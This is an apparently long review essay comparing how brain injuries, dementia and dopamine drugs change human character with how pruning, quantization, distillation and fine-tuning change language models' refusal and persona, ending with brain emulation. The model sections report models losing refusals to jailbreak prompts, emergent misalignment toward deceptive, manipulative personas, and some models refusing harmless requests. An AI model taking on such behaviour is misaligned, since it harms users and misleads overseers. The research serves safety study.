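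McCormick and colleagues also compared these patients with the six vmPFC patients Koenigs had tested on the same cases. The vmPFC patients approved of 71% of the killings, about twice the rate of the men with amnesia. But that is only 6 percentage points above McCormick's healthy group, so most of the gap arises because the men with amnesia approved of unusually few.

Craver, Keven and colleagues (2016), in *Moral judgment in episodic amnesia*, did not find this reluctance. McCormick and colleagues suggest two reasons: Craver's patients had damage beyond the hippocampus, possibly in the amygdala, and Craver asked them what was morally acceptable instead of what they would do. Verfaellie, Hunsberger and Keane (2021), in *Episodic processes in moral decisions*, asked patients with amnesia the moral question in both a personal and an abstract form, and the wording made no difference. All the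 patients but one were less willing than healthy people to accept harm for a greater good, and the exception had damage that extended into the amygdala on both sides. This fits McCormick's first explanation better than the second, but it is only one patient.

People with hippocampal damage also respond strongly to other people's wrongdoing. In an experiment the review describes, when they learned that someone had done something wrong, they lowered their opinion of his character even more than healthy people did. Patients with vmPFC damage hardly changed their opinion.

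However, their own characters had changed somewhat. McCormick and colleagues asked close relatives to rate the five men as they had been before the illness and as they were now, on seven-point scales. The men had become more easily overwhelmed (by 2.4 points) and more dependent (by 2.0). Irritability rose by only 0.2 points, compared with 2.1 in an earlier study of seven vmPFC patients. On most of the other scales, including insensitivity and impulsivity, the two groups did not clearly differ, but with so few patients, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. The same rating can also have different causes. For example, a man with amnesia may show little initiative because he forgets what he meant to start.

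A person who cannot remember her own conduct may still be able to describe her character. In 2003, Stanley Klein and colleagues reported on a woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease who rated her own traits consistently. Her ratings matched her family's account of her personality before the illness, but not their account of it at the time. She seems to have kept a summary of her character separately from the memories behind it, and the disease prevented her from updating it. Self-description is therefore a poor test of whether someone's values have survived, because a person can still describe her old character accurately after it has changed.

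### Losing half of the brain

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by removing one cerebral hemisphere or cutting its connections to the rest of the brain, mostly in children. In a 1997 report on 58 of these patients, Eileen Vining and colleagues at Johns Hopkins remarked that the children seemed to keep their personalities and sense of humour. No other operation removes so much of the brain, so this would be striking evidence if it were more than a clinical impression. Follow-up studies mainly record seizures, movement, language and intelligence, and rarely test whether a child is as honest or kind as before.

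The operation also differs from deleting half of a working network, because the removed hemisphere has usually been diseased for years and the other may already have taken over much of its work. It leaves one vmPFC in place, whereas EVR's surgery damaged both sides. Young children's values are also still forming, so even a careful comparison of before and after would reveal little about how such a loss would affect an adult's settled character.

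### Who still seems the same person

Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, surveyed 248 people close to patients with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly destroys the ability to move. About three-quarters were the patients' spouses or partners. On average, respondents had noticed the first symptoms eight years earlier. The table gives their average answers.

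| Question | ALS (58 patients) | Alzheimer's disease (114) | Frontotemporal dementia (76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the patient still the same person underneath? (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| Do you still know who the patient is? (1 to 5) | 4.59 | 3.77 | 3.41 |
| How deep are the changes? (0 to 100) | 54.0 | 75.1 | 80.6 |
| Does the patient seem like a stranger? (1 to 4) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
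| How impaired is the patient's daily life? (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

The diseases impaired daily life about equally, so general severity does not explain the differences in the other rows. Families of patients with ALS mostly still recognised them as the same people, whereas Alzheimer's disease considerably weakened that recognition. On the first question, the gap between the scores for Alzheimer's and ALS is more than twice the gap between those for Alzheimer's and frontotemporal dementia.

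To find out which symptoms mattered, Strohminger and Nichols asked how much each patient had changed on 64 traits. Their analysis used the 15 most closely tied to morality, such as honesty, loyalty and compassion, and the 15 least closely tied to it, such as curiosity, humour and energy. The respondents also rated memory loss, language problems and other symptoms. A statistical model then estimated how closely each kind of change went with the sense that the patient had become someone else, while holding the others constant. With every quantity measured in standard deviations, the main result was roughly

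identity change = 0.73 × moral change + 0.15 × language loss − 0.03 × memory loss + other small terms.

If two wives differ by one standard deviation in their ratings of moral change but give the same ratings on every other predictor, the model predicts that their ratings of identity change will differ by 0.73 standard deviations. If they differ only on memory loss, it predicts almost no difference. The coefficient for change in non-moral traits was also about zero. Together, the predictors accounted for 65% of the variation in perceived identity change.

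Separate models for the two dementias gave similar results for moral change. In frontotemporal dementia, where the model used symptoms instead of traits, the coefficient was 0.80, but one of the four "moral" symptoms was apathy, which need not involve a change in what a person thinks is right. In Alzheimer's disease, the coefficient was a little over 0.5 for moral change and 0.28 for memory loss. The memory loss coefficient was not statistically significant, but an estimate of that size from 114 families is compatible with a substantial effect. *Neurodegeneration and Identity* says that amnesia had no measurable impact, which is a weaker claim than saying that families don't mind being forgotten.

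These ratings measure how respondents perceived the patients. The same person rated both the patient's morals and how much he still seemed like himself, so a wife who feels that her husband has become a stranger may rate him as less loyal for that reason. The respondents were volunteers from online support groups, and a fifth of those who began the survey did not finish it. The averages in the table cannot prove that people with ALS or Alzheimer's disease kept their values, because they describe how much the patients still seemed like themselves, not how much their moral traits had changed. Even ALS is an imperfect comparison, because many people with it meet the criteria for frontotemporal dementia.

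The survey does support the more limited conclusion that families who saw little moral change usually still saw the patient as the same person. This was largely true even of patients who had forgotten a great deal.

Moral change was also associated with a worse relationship between patient and carer. This association disappeared when Strohminger and Nichols controlled for perceived identity, so they suggest that moral change harms a relationship by making the patient seem like someone else. The associations were weaker when they tested the reverse order, in which a failing relationship makes the patient seem different. However, a survey taken at a single time cannot rule out that order.

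### Kindness in Alzheimer's disease

Direct ratings of character in Alzheimer's disease show losses. In *Changes in personality traits in patients with Alzheimer's Disease*, Lopes, Bahia and colleagues (2022) asked the spouses or children of 30 patients to rate the patient on seven-point scales, both as they were at the time of the study and as they had been ten years earlier.

| Trait | Ten years earlier | Now |
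|---|---|---|
| Competence | 5.63 | 2.72 |
| Dynamism | 5.34 | 2.93 |
| Kindness | 5.77 | 4.20 |
| Pro-sociability | 5.85 | 5.25 |
| Trust in people | 4.90 | 4.52 |

Competence and dynamism fell most. The change in trust was small enough to be due to chance, but kindness fell by more than a point and a half. An earlier analysis of 592 patients, which Lopes and colleagues cite, also found large changes in personality. Patients had become less outgoing, less organised and careful, and more prone to fear and sadness.

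Some of the reported loss of kindness may be forgetfulness that relatives mistook for indifference. Some of the change may also be ordinary ageing, since the study had no comparison group. The dilemma studies in Capitani's review found that Alzheimer's patients typically keep their aversion to causing harm. They also break the law much less often than people with bvFTD. Alzheimer's therefore spares character compared with bvFTD, but the relatives' ratings don't support the claim that it leaves character unchanged.

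A relative's sense of loss can also have causes other than a change in character. Lewis and Riley (2021), in *Are spousal carers’ perceptions of continuity and discontinuity within the relationship influenced*, questioned 35 people caring for a husband, wife or partner with dementia, all of whom had been happy with the relationship before the illness. Those who felt the relationship had been replaced by something different tended to report more difficult behaviour, such as aggression, and more need for help with everyday tasks. Cognitive decline and depression were not clearly linked to this feeling.

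The finding on cognitive decline is weak because answers to the memory questions did not agree well with one another and the sample was too small to detect any but strong correlations. The finding about everyday help matters more here. A man who needs his wife to wash and dress him may no longer seem to her to be her husband, even if he still wants the same things for her.

### Change for the worse and change for the better

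Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom object that people who call a patient "a different person" only mean that he is unlike his old self. He still owes his debts and does not need a new passport. Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu tried to answer this objection in *The moral self and moral duties* (2020). They asked 290 Americans to imagine that a scientist had swapped the brains of a loved one and a stranger. If the swap changed nothing else, 76% said that the patient with their loved one's brain was their real loved one. The figure was 63% if both patients had also lost their memories, and 51% if both had lost their consciences.

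Participants then had to choose which patient would live. They were more likely to save neither when the patients had lost their consciences. Everett and colleagues infer that people were judging something close to identity, since a duty to a loved one should not end merely because that person has become less like their earlier self. But some participants may have been unwilling to save anyone who had no conscience. Even if participants were judging only similarity, this would matter little for the survival of values, because values survive to the extent that the later person favours and refuses the same things as the earlier one.

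A 2015 finding by the philosopher Kevin Tobia is more troublesome for studies that rely on relatives. He gave people versions of the story of Phineas Gage. In one, a kind man became cruel after his accident, and in another, a cruel man became kind. People were more inclined to say that the man who became cruel was no longer the same person, although the two stories described the same change in opposite directions.

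If relatives judge in the same way, their answers do not measure how much a patient's values have changed. Suppose a stroke makes one man harsher and another man gentler by the same amount. The first man's wife may say she has lost her husband, while the second man's wife may say he is finally himself. A survey that asked only whether each patient was the same person would record one change of character instead of two. The gap between frontotemporal dementia and the other diseases in Strohminger and Nichols's survey could partly reflect the direction of the changes, not only their size.

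In 2020, Marcie King and colleagues at the University of Iowa reported on patients whose personality and behaviour had improved after a brain injury, according to people who knew them well. Brain damage can therefore change moral character for better or worse, just as rounding made one of Kaya's chat models more compliant with harmful requests and another less.

Apparent improvements in character after brain damage require as much care to interpret as apparent declines. A man may quarrel less because he has become gentler, or because he has become too apathetic to argue. The baseline can also be misleading. If a slow-growing tumour had made a woman irritable for years before surgeons removed it, her family may be comparing her with how she was when she was already ill.

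## Where character is stored in brains and in models

A child can lose half of her brain and still seem like the same child to her doctors, yet EVR's character changed after damage to one part of his frontal lobes. Similarly, pruning half of Llama's weights left its average safety score unchanged in *UniComp*'s tests, while rounding errors too small to show up in a perplexity check changed how often Kaya's Llama complied with jailbreak prompts. Both contrasts might depend on how many parts of a system carry a trait. A trait carried by many parts should survive the loss of some of them, while the survival of a trait carried by a few should depend on those few.

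### One unit or a hundred

Suppose an agent holds back from hitting people as long as a signal, normally 1, stays above 0.5. The signal could be carried by a single unit or be the average of 100 units. An injury then silences a tenth of all units at random. The single-unit agent has a 10% chance of losing its restraint. In the 100-unit agent, the signal falls to about 0.9, so its restraint almost certainly holds.

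Small errors spread over every unit have a similar effect. If each unit picks up an independent error with a standard deviation s of 0.5, a single unit falls below the threshold 16% of the time. Averaging n units shrinks the spread to s/√n, or 0.05 here, which puts the threshold ten standard deviations away. But averaging cancels only independent errors. If the errors of any two units have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

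s² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

When ρ is only 0.1, the spread rises from 0.05 to 0.17, and the restraint fails about once in 800 trials. Location also matters, because one small stroke can destroy all 100 units if they sit side by side.

### The refusal direction

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers. A direction is a fixed pattern across that list, with some numbers raised and others lowered in set proportions. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction largely controls whether many chat models refuse a request. A model is more likely to refuse when its activity follows that pattern more strongly.

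A single direction is a pattern across thousands of numbers, not a single unit. In a list of 5,120 numbers, a random disturbance typically has only about a seventieth (1/√5120) of its size along any given direction. Scattered errors should therefore barely affect refusal unless they line up with the pattern.

Chhabra and Khalili, in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for the refusal direction in compressed copies of two Llama models. A single direction still governed refusal in every copy. It had turned by about 8 degrees or less in the rounded copies (a cosine of at least 0.99 with the original direction) and much further in the pruned copies, as the table shows. Half of the Wanda copies were calibrated on harmful requests with refusals, and half on harmless instructions.

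| Model | Cosine with original direction | Plain harmful requests not refused | Not refused with an adversarial suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 1 | 16% | 9% |
| Smallest weights removed | 0.34 | 60% | 35% |
| Wanda, sample of refusals | 0.35 | 17% | 13% |
| Wanda, harmless sample | 0.54 | 17% | 24% |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Wanda, sample of refusals | 0.73 | 1% | 4% |
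| Wanda, harmless sample | 0.90 | 4% | 13% |

Chhabra and Khalili conclude that pruning is less safe than rounding because it turns the refusal direction, but their figures support this only weakly. Two of the Llama 2 copies had almost the same cosine, but one failed to refuse 60% of plain requests and the other 17%. The Llama 3 copy whose direction had turned less lost more refusals. In most of the pruned copies, the best direction also came from a different layer or token than in the original, which by itself could lower the cosine. The comparison also favours rounding, because every copy was half the size of its original, and for rounding that means a mild 8 bits per weight. The choice of sample seems to have mattered more than the angle, since both models resisted the adversarial suffixes better when the sample included refusals.

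Refusal may also depend on only a few components of the network. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, cite findings that 50 attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) carry safety behaviour in Llama models, and that 5% of neurons can account for over 90% of the effect. To test whether training determines this concentration, they used three methods to teach three pretrained models to refuse: imitating good answers, imitating answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and learning to prefer good answers to bad ones.

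In Llama 3.1 8B, a single attention head had the largest effect after training by plain imitation, and it worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, one late layer dominated, and after preference training, the effect was spread over many layers. In Gemma 2 9B, plain imitation and preference training both spread refusal fairly evenly. How concentrated refusal is therefore depends on the model and its training. Spreading refusal out also led Gemma to refuse about a third of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with under 1% after training with reasoning.

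### Recognising harm and refusing

A model's signal that a request is harmful is separate from its signal to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's activity on the last token of a request with its activity on the last formatting token before the reply. When the model wrongly accepted a harmful request, its activity at the end of the request still resembled its activity on other harmful requests, but just before the reply it resembled the activity on requests the model accepts.

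The researchers then added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness signal changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly". Strengthening the refusal signal generally left the answer at "No", although it made the model refuse the same requests without the question. Retraining that made models accept harmful requests hardly changed the harmfulness signal. A model can therefore stop refusing harmful requests but keep the signal that marks them as harmful. *HARC* (2026) treats this separation as a weakness and reports that training the two signals to work together makes models safer.

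*Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) describes a similar split when the lossy copy is of the prompt. Some systems condense a long prompt into a shorter internal form before the chat model processes it. The chat model then recovers the meaning but refuses less reliably. The paper suggests this happens because the condensing program learned only to preserve meaning, so its output doesn't activate the refusal direction strongly enough.

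Orgad and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, studied models much as neurologists study brain injuries, by removing small sets of weights and checking which abilities disappeared. One set, no more than 0.001% of the weights, was critical for writing harmful answers. Without it, the models wrote far fewer harmful answers but could still recognise and explain harm. Most general abilities survived, though the models followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests. Removing random weights of similar size did not have this effect. The same method could not isolate factual knowledge, so not every ability is this concentrated.

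In a model with 8 billion weights, 0.001% is about 80,000 weights. Pruning half of all the model's weights at random would leave about 40,000 of these in place. An ability can therefore depend on a tiny share of a network and still involve many weights.

### Personas

Broader traits also correspond to directions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits. Researchers can use them to strengthen or weaken a trait, or measure a model's activity along them to detect a change in character. Anthropic reports that a chat model's ordinary helpful manner lies along one such direction, which it calls the Assistant Axis. However, *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that a model represents the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently depending on the character it is playing,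 so a vector taken from the usual assistant may miss a change in a model that has already drifted away from that role.

In *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) brought out different personalities in one model by selecting which weights to remove, without further training. In Llama 2 13B, the selections for introversion and extraversion differed at only about 1.3% of positions on average. Some other personality changes failed, mostly where the selections differed even less.

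Ordinary pruning doesn't select for personality, and it can damage a model's ability to play a character. In *Persona-Pruner*, Kim, Tack and colleagues (2026) found that role-playing often deteriorated severely. Choosing what to keep according to a description of the character avoided up to 93.8% of the loss seen with the best rival method. Another language model scored how well the answers fitted the character. A copy could do well on that test by keeping a manner of speaking, even if its values had changed.

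### Emergent misalignment

A small change in training can broadly alter a model's character. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) trained models to write insecure computer code and found harmful behaviour unrelated to code, which they call emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives rates of 20% for answers to eight selected questions and 6% for answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. Most of the effect disappeared when the same kind of code was described as material for a security course. The model seems to have learned something about what sort of character writes such code.

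Nadaf looked for that character in Qwen2.5 14B before any bad training. The model processed the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once with the speaker described as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in the model's activity came from the description of the speaker. For each of four subjects, including code and medicine, Nadaf kept the four directions that captured most of this difference. The four sets of directions overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones would.

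Training on bad advice made 27.7% of answers misaligned. When Nadaf blocked activity in the shared directions during training, none were misaligned, while blocking random directions made no difference. Adding the pattern to the untouched model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. This is strong evidence that a few directions can carry a broad change of character, but it comes from one model. Blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so part of the protection may come from learning less. The security-course comparison also didn't work as expected in this model, because the supposedly innocent version of the code led to at least as many misaligned answers as the other version.

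Orgad and colleagues removed a small set of weights before the bad training. The models still learned the narrow task but became less misaligned elsewhere than they would have with those weights. Removing weights identified from one kind of bad advice often protected against another kind. Removing the weights behind harmful answers did not help, so complying with a harmful request and having a bad character seem to depend on different parts of the network.

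In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found that bad training in four models strengthened internal features linked to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened those linked to being an assistant. They traced the features to web pages with recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that such explanations are unlikely to generalise, because they depend heavily on particular training sets.

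### What lesions and compression have in common

Moral knowledge can remain in both brains and models after moral conduct is lost. EVR could state the norms he was no longer able to live by, and Zhao's retrained models still encoded the harmfulness of requests they accepted. The reasons may differ. Marazziti, Baroni and colleagues (2013) argue in *The neurobiology of moral sense* that verbal reasoning does not ensure moral behaviour when the emotional mechanisms behind it fail, but nobody has shown that a chat model's refusals depend on anything like an emotion.

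Some of the resemblance could also come from the tests. Answering a question about right and wrong is usually easier than behaving well unprompted, so almost any general damage might spare the answers for longer. Neurologists guard against this by looking for patients with the opposite pattern, who behave well but answer badly. The closest evidence in models comes from Orgad and colleagues, who found that largely different weights support refusing a request, detecting harm and explaining it. In principle, a model could therefore lose any one of these abilities alone.

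In both brains and models, the location of damage also matters, often more than the amount, as Lockwood's patients and Kaya's shuffled errors showed. In *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, Llama 2 7B kept more of its refusal behavior when pruning spared the parts most important for it.

The amount of loss still matters. Refusal of plainly harmful requests fell along with general ability across *UniComp*'s copies. Severe rounding can also create faults that mild rounding does not. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) reports that three models, when rounded to 3 bits per weight, gave stereotyped answers to 6 to 21% of the questions on which they had previously shown no bias.

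### Damage before values are learned

People who suffer vmPFC damage in early childhood tend to reason worse about moral questions than people who suffer it as adults. The nearest equivalent in a model would be compressing it before its developers train its values. Developers often make small chat models this way, because aligning a small student costs less than aligning its teacher.

Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, argue that this order is a mistake. Training on preferences usually rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. It maximizes

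average reward − β × KL(p_model ‖ p_start).

The solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the reward for a kind answer is 5β higher than for all others, which multiplies its odds by about 148. If the starting model gives the kind answer 1% of the time, training raises this to 60%. If distillation has cut it to 0.01%, the same training raises it to only 1.5%. A behaviour that has become very rare is also unlikely to appear during training, so there is little chance to reward it.

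Cha and Cho used small SmolLM2 models to compare aligning a model before and after distillation. Aligning a model with 360 million weights and then distilling it gave higher rewards than distilling it first and then aligning the student, which had 135 million. But the reward measured only how closely the text resembled another small model's most typical output, not a moral value or a rare behaviour. Aligning first also meant aligning the larger model, which may have learned better simply because of its size.

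*Beyond Perplexity* (2024) pruned Llama 2 7B by removing half its weights, either before or after training it to follow instructions. With each of four pruning methods, the models pruned first were more useful and less toxic. With scattered Wanda pruning, for example, they scored 5.25 out of 10 on a conversation test, while those pruned afterwards scored 3.86. However, the models pruned first showed more stereotyping overall. They were more truthful in four of the eight comparisons and less truthful in the other four.

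Early damage therefore reduced ability less than late damage, the reverse of what the childhood cases would suggest. The models pruned first probably did better because they had a whole course of training in which to adapt to the loss, while those pruned last had none. Neither experiment tested whether a model could explain right and wrong but failed to act accordingly, so neither reproduces the difference between EVR and the children.

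### Where the comparison fails

Chat models learn restraint late in training. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) found that over successive training stages, models refused sensitive questions about culture more often, but the answers they still gave did not become less accurate. The paper concludes that safety training blocks answers without removing the underlying knowledge, although accuracy may also have held steady because the models stopped answering the harder questions. Nguyen and colleagues cite work showing that safety training can depend on the first few tokens of a reply. But it changes more than whether a model refuses. In successive versions of OLMo 3 7B, Orgad and colleagues found that the weights behind harmful answers became gradually easier to separate from those behind useful abilities, especially once the model had learned to prefer good answers to bad ones.

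A brain inherits some drives rather than learning them. According to Marazziti and colleagues, catching another person's emotion relies on an older neural system than working out that person's point of view, and a reluctance to harm others may have evolved because it helped groups survive. They present much of this as hypothesis. If it is right, a person who loses learned restraint may still have inherited sympathy, as well as inherited anger. A pretrained model inherits neither and has only the tendencies it learned from text.

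The kinds of damage also differ. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) notes that rounding treats all weights alike. A stroke or surgery destroys a region and the fibres that pass through it, and the rest of the brain then reorganises over months. Deleting neighbouring layers of a network and retraining it would resemble this more closely than rounding does. Distillation into a model with random starting weights does not resemble any brain injury.

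Refusal is also much narrower than character. A man who declines to help with a poisoning may still neglect his children. Tang and Yen's student models learned to accept harm without complying with more harmful requests, so a model's refusals can stay the same while its other choices change. Emergent misalignment is closer to what families describe after a brain injury, but it results from new training, not from loss.

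### Experiments that would test the analogy

The most direct test would be to train copies of one pretrained model to refuse, each by one of the three methods that Nguyen and colleagues compared. Researchers would measure how concentrated refusal is in each copy, then remove the same number of weights from each, either scattered at random or in one block. If redundancy protects a trait, the copies with widely spread refusal should keep more of it after scattered damage. If they keep no more than other copies with equal general ability, the idea is wrong for models.

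A better test of whether order matters would prune one copy of a model before training its values and another copy afterwards, and give both the same amount of further training on text unrelated to morals. That would separate the effect of early damage from the benefit of time to recover. If models resemble the clinical cases, early pruning should impair both moral judgement and conduct, while late pruning should mainly impair conduct.

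If the idea is right, many small, scattered injuries should change a patient's character less than a single vmPFC injury of the same total volume, except where scans show that the scattered injuries have cut the vmPFC's connections to the rest of the brain. Researchers could test this by comparing the two groups of patients using relatives' ratings and Lockwood's test of effort for a stranger.

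## Which details a brain emulation would have to keep

Anyone who builds a brain emulation has to choose which kinds of detail to include, and some of the details that are hardest to scan strongly influence what people want. An emulation that left out a chemical such as dopamine would be wrong in the same way everywhere that chemical acts, whereas a stroke damages one part of the brain. Spreading a trait over many units would do little to protect it from such an omission, because spreading protects only against independent errors.

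### How an emulation would be made

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out a three-stage plan to scan a brain, interpret the scan, and simulate the result. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how the stages work today. After death, technicians preserve the brain's structure with chemicals, then cut the brain into slices that are often only tens of nanometres thick. Electron microscopes photograph the slices. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

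Electron microscope images show little about the molecules that determine how strong a connection is or how easily a neuron fires, so researchers have to estimate these properties from other kinds of scan or from recordings of living brains. A computer then runs the model, which exchanges signals with a simulated or robotic body.

The scan does not capture the brain's activity at the time. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the emulation to lose only its most recent memories as a result, because people whose brain activity stopped for a while after they nearly drowned in cold water have recovered and were still themselves.

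They also distinguish an emulation from a simulation. If x(t) is the state of the brain at time t, I its input and O its output, then

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original, within some tolerance. An emulation must also follow the same rule from each state to the next. Its outputs can't match the original's forever, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, which makes tiny initial differences grow. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore accept an emulation that stays within the range of what the original might have done with the same random disturbances. By this standard, the emulation may make different individual choices, such as what to order for lunch, as long as its overall tendencies don't change, for example by making it more willing to steal.

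Their criterion for having emulated a particular person is looser: the emulation's activity must resemble that person's brain more than any other brain, and it should retain most of the person's memories and skills. The criterion doesn't mention values. EVR would probably have met it after his operation, because he still had his memory and intelligence, and his brain was presumably still more like his old brain than like anyone else's.

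### Eleven levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels at which a computer could model a brain, each adding detail to the one before. They do not discuss motives level by level, so the table's last column is an inference from what each level leaves out.

| Level | What the model represents | What it could lose that bears on motives |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational modules | Reasoning in general terms | Everything personal; a programmer would have to supply the motives |
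| 2. Brain regions | Connections between regions, the same for all people | Whatever makes one person's motives differ from another's |
| 3. Groups of neurons | Average activity over time | Attachments and aversions that depend on particular synapses or on timing |
| 4. Spiking neurons | Each neuron's firing and the changing state of its synapses | The influence of dopamine, hormones and similar chemicals |
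| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, voltages and the current effect of such chemicals | How the chemicals rise and fall with hunger, stress or a drug |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | Slow changes in proteins and gene activity that help make learning last |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and activity of genes | Differences in how proteins have combined and where they sit in the cell |
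| 8–9. Protein complexes | The form and location of combined proteins | Chance events involving a few molecules |
| 10–11. Single molecules and quantum effects | Individual molecules and their physics | Nothing known |

In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop, most experts thought an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two were more optimistic about simpler models, and two thought the first emulations might need parts of levels 8 and 9. John Fiala, who proposed the list of levels, thought level 4 was the minimum for capturing an individual, but that a full account of the brain's computation probably required level 6 or beyond.

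These estimates assume what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that above some level, behaviour no longer depends on the finer details. Unlike turbulent water, a computer has this property, since one can predict what a program will do without tracking the currents in its chips. They conclude that emulation is infeasible if the brain has no such level. The level might also differ between traits. A model of spiking neurons could be detailed enough to reproduce a person's arithmetic but too coarse to reproduce their patience.

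Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as dopamine, that adjust how neurons respond. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that modelling every interaction with them was "probably crucial" because they affect mood and learning. Scientists knew of more than 200 neuromodulators in 2008. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues reported that brain models still mostly omitted them.

Builders must also round the numbers at whatever level they choose. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, note that some neural models use 8 bits per number or fewer, since small savings per synapse add up over a whole brain. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that rounding a continuous signal does no harm if the error is smaller than the brain's own noise. With M bits, the ratio of signal to rounding error is about

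20 × log₁₀(2^M) decibels,

or 48 decibels at 8 bits. This reasoning is less reassuring for stored synapse strengths. The brain's noise changes from moment to moment and tends to average out, but a rounded synapse has the same error every time it is used. Kaya's language models had fixed errors of this kind, and the direction in which they shifted depended on the pattern of the errors.

### Where brain emulation stands in 2026

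The largest complete brain map so far is of a male fruit fly. It covers more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, including the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, half a million times as many, and Januszewski and Jain write that modelling it "remains out of reach". The largest piece of human brain imaged in comparable detail is a cubic millimetre of cortex. People have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons, by Zanichelli and colleagues' count. At about $100 per neuron, the price of recent zebrafish maps, mapping a whole human brain would cost more than $8 trillion.

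Recordings of activity lag behind the maps. No one has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once with single-cell precision. For humans, researchers would have to use the structure of most neurons to infer how they behave, and nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

In March 2026, a video of a simulated fly from the company Eon Systems drew millions of views. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that a model of about 140,000 connected neurons receives signals for taste and touch, and that a few of its output neurons steer a simulated body. The simulated fly feeds when it tastes sugar. A real fly's response would also depend on whether it was hungry. Hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing from the model, as the company acknowledges, so in a sense it has a fly's reflexes without its motives.

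Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that the simulated body has its own programs for walking and grooming, which the brain model only switches on, so even random signals could produce convincing fly behaviour. The virtual world was also so simple that there may have been only one sensible action at each step. The same objection applies to character, since an emulated person might seem considerate in a simple, well-supervised world that gave them no occasion to act otherwise. Some patients with frontal injuries similarly manage well until they leave hospital.

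Stanford researchers plan to train a model of the human brain on data collected over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), though questions remain about whether this is feasible or useful. A model that learns to predict brain data need not follow the brain's own rule f, so it could be a simulation rather than an emulation.

### Changed motives with the same wiring

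Drugs for Parkinson's disease provide the best evidence that a wiring map would not be enough. The disease kills neurons that release dopamine, a chemical that affects both movement and how strongly rewards motivate people. Drugs called dopamine agonists activate dopamine receptors and make movement easier. In some patients, they also cause compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour, known as impulse control disorders.

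The largest study covered more than 3,000 patients and found such disorders in 14%, according to the German guideline *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium*. A third of those affected had more than one. The cumulative risk rises over time. In a French study cited in the guideline, 46% of patients on agonists developed a disorder within five years.

Some of these people might have started gambling anyway. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) found problems with impulse control in 15.4% of 253 patients on agonists and 6.9% of 217 not taking them. Parkinson's disease could also be partly responsible, since it damages the brain. But people with pituitary tumours take the same kind of drug without having Parkinson's. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on impulse-control disorders* combined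 ten studies of such patients and found that the odds of a disorder were 2.4 times as high in those who took the drugs. The increase in gambling alone was not statistically significant.

The behaviour often lessens when patients reduce or stop the drug. *Progress of non‐motor symptoms in early‐onset Parkinson's disease* advises that lowering the dose usually helps, and Lu, Xun and Wang, in *Pathological gambling in a patient on piribedil*, cite a follow-up study in which patients who cut down or stopped improved to varying degrees. There is little evidence on how many recover completely. Kon, Ueno and colleagues (2018), in *The factors associated with impulse control behaviors in Parkinson's disease*, found only four earlier reports on this question.

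Nobody has mapped these patients' connections before and after treatment, and months on a drug may alter some synapses. Still, a permanent change in synapses would not explain why the compulsion fades when the dose is lowered. A man taking an agonist may gamble away his savings while knowing that he is harming his family, so the drug seems to change his motives or his restraint rather than his moral knowledge.

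Two emulations built from one connectome could want different things if they ran with different amounts of simulated dopamine. Their operators might be able to correct this by adjusting a setting, which is easier than restoring lost synapses. But they would need to know how the particular person responds to dopamine, because the same amount of dopamine activity affects people differently. Dopamine agonists, for example, cause compulsions in some patients but not in most.

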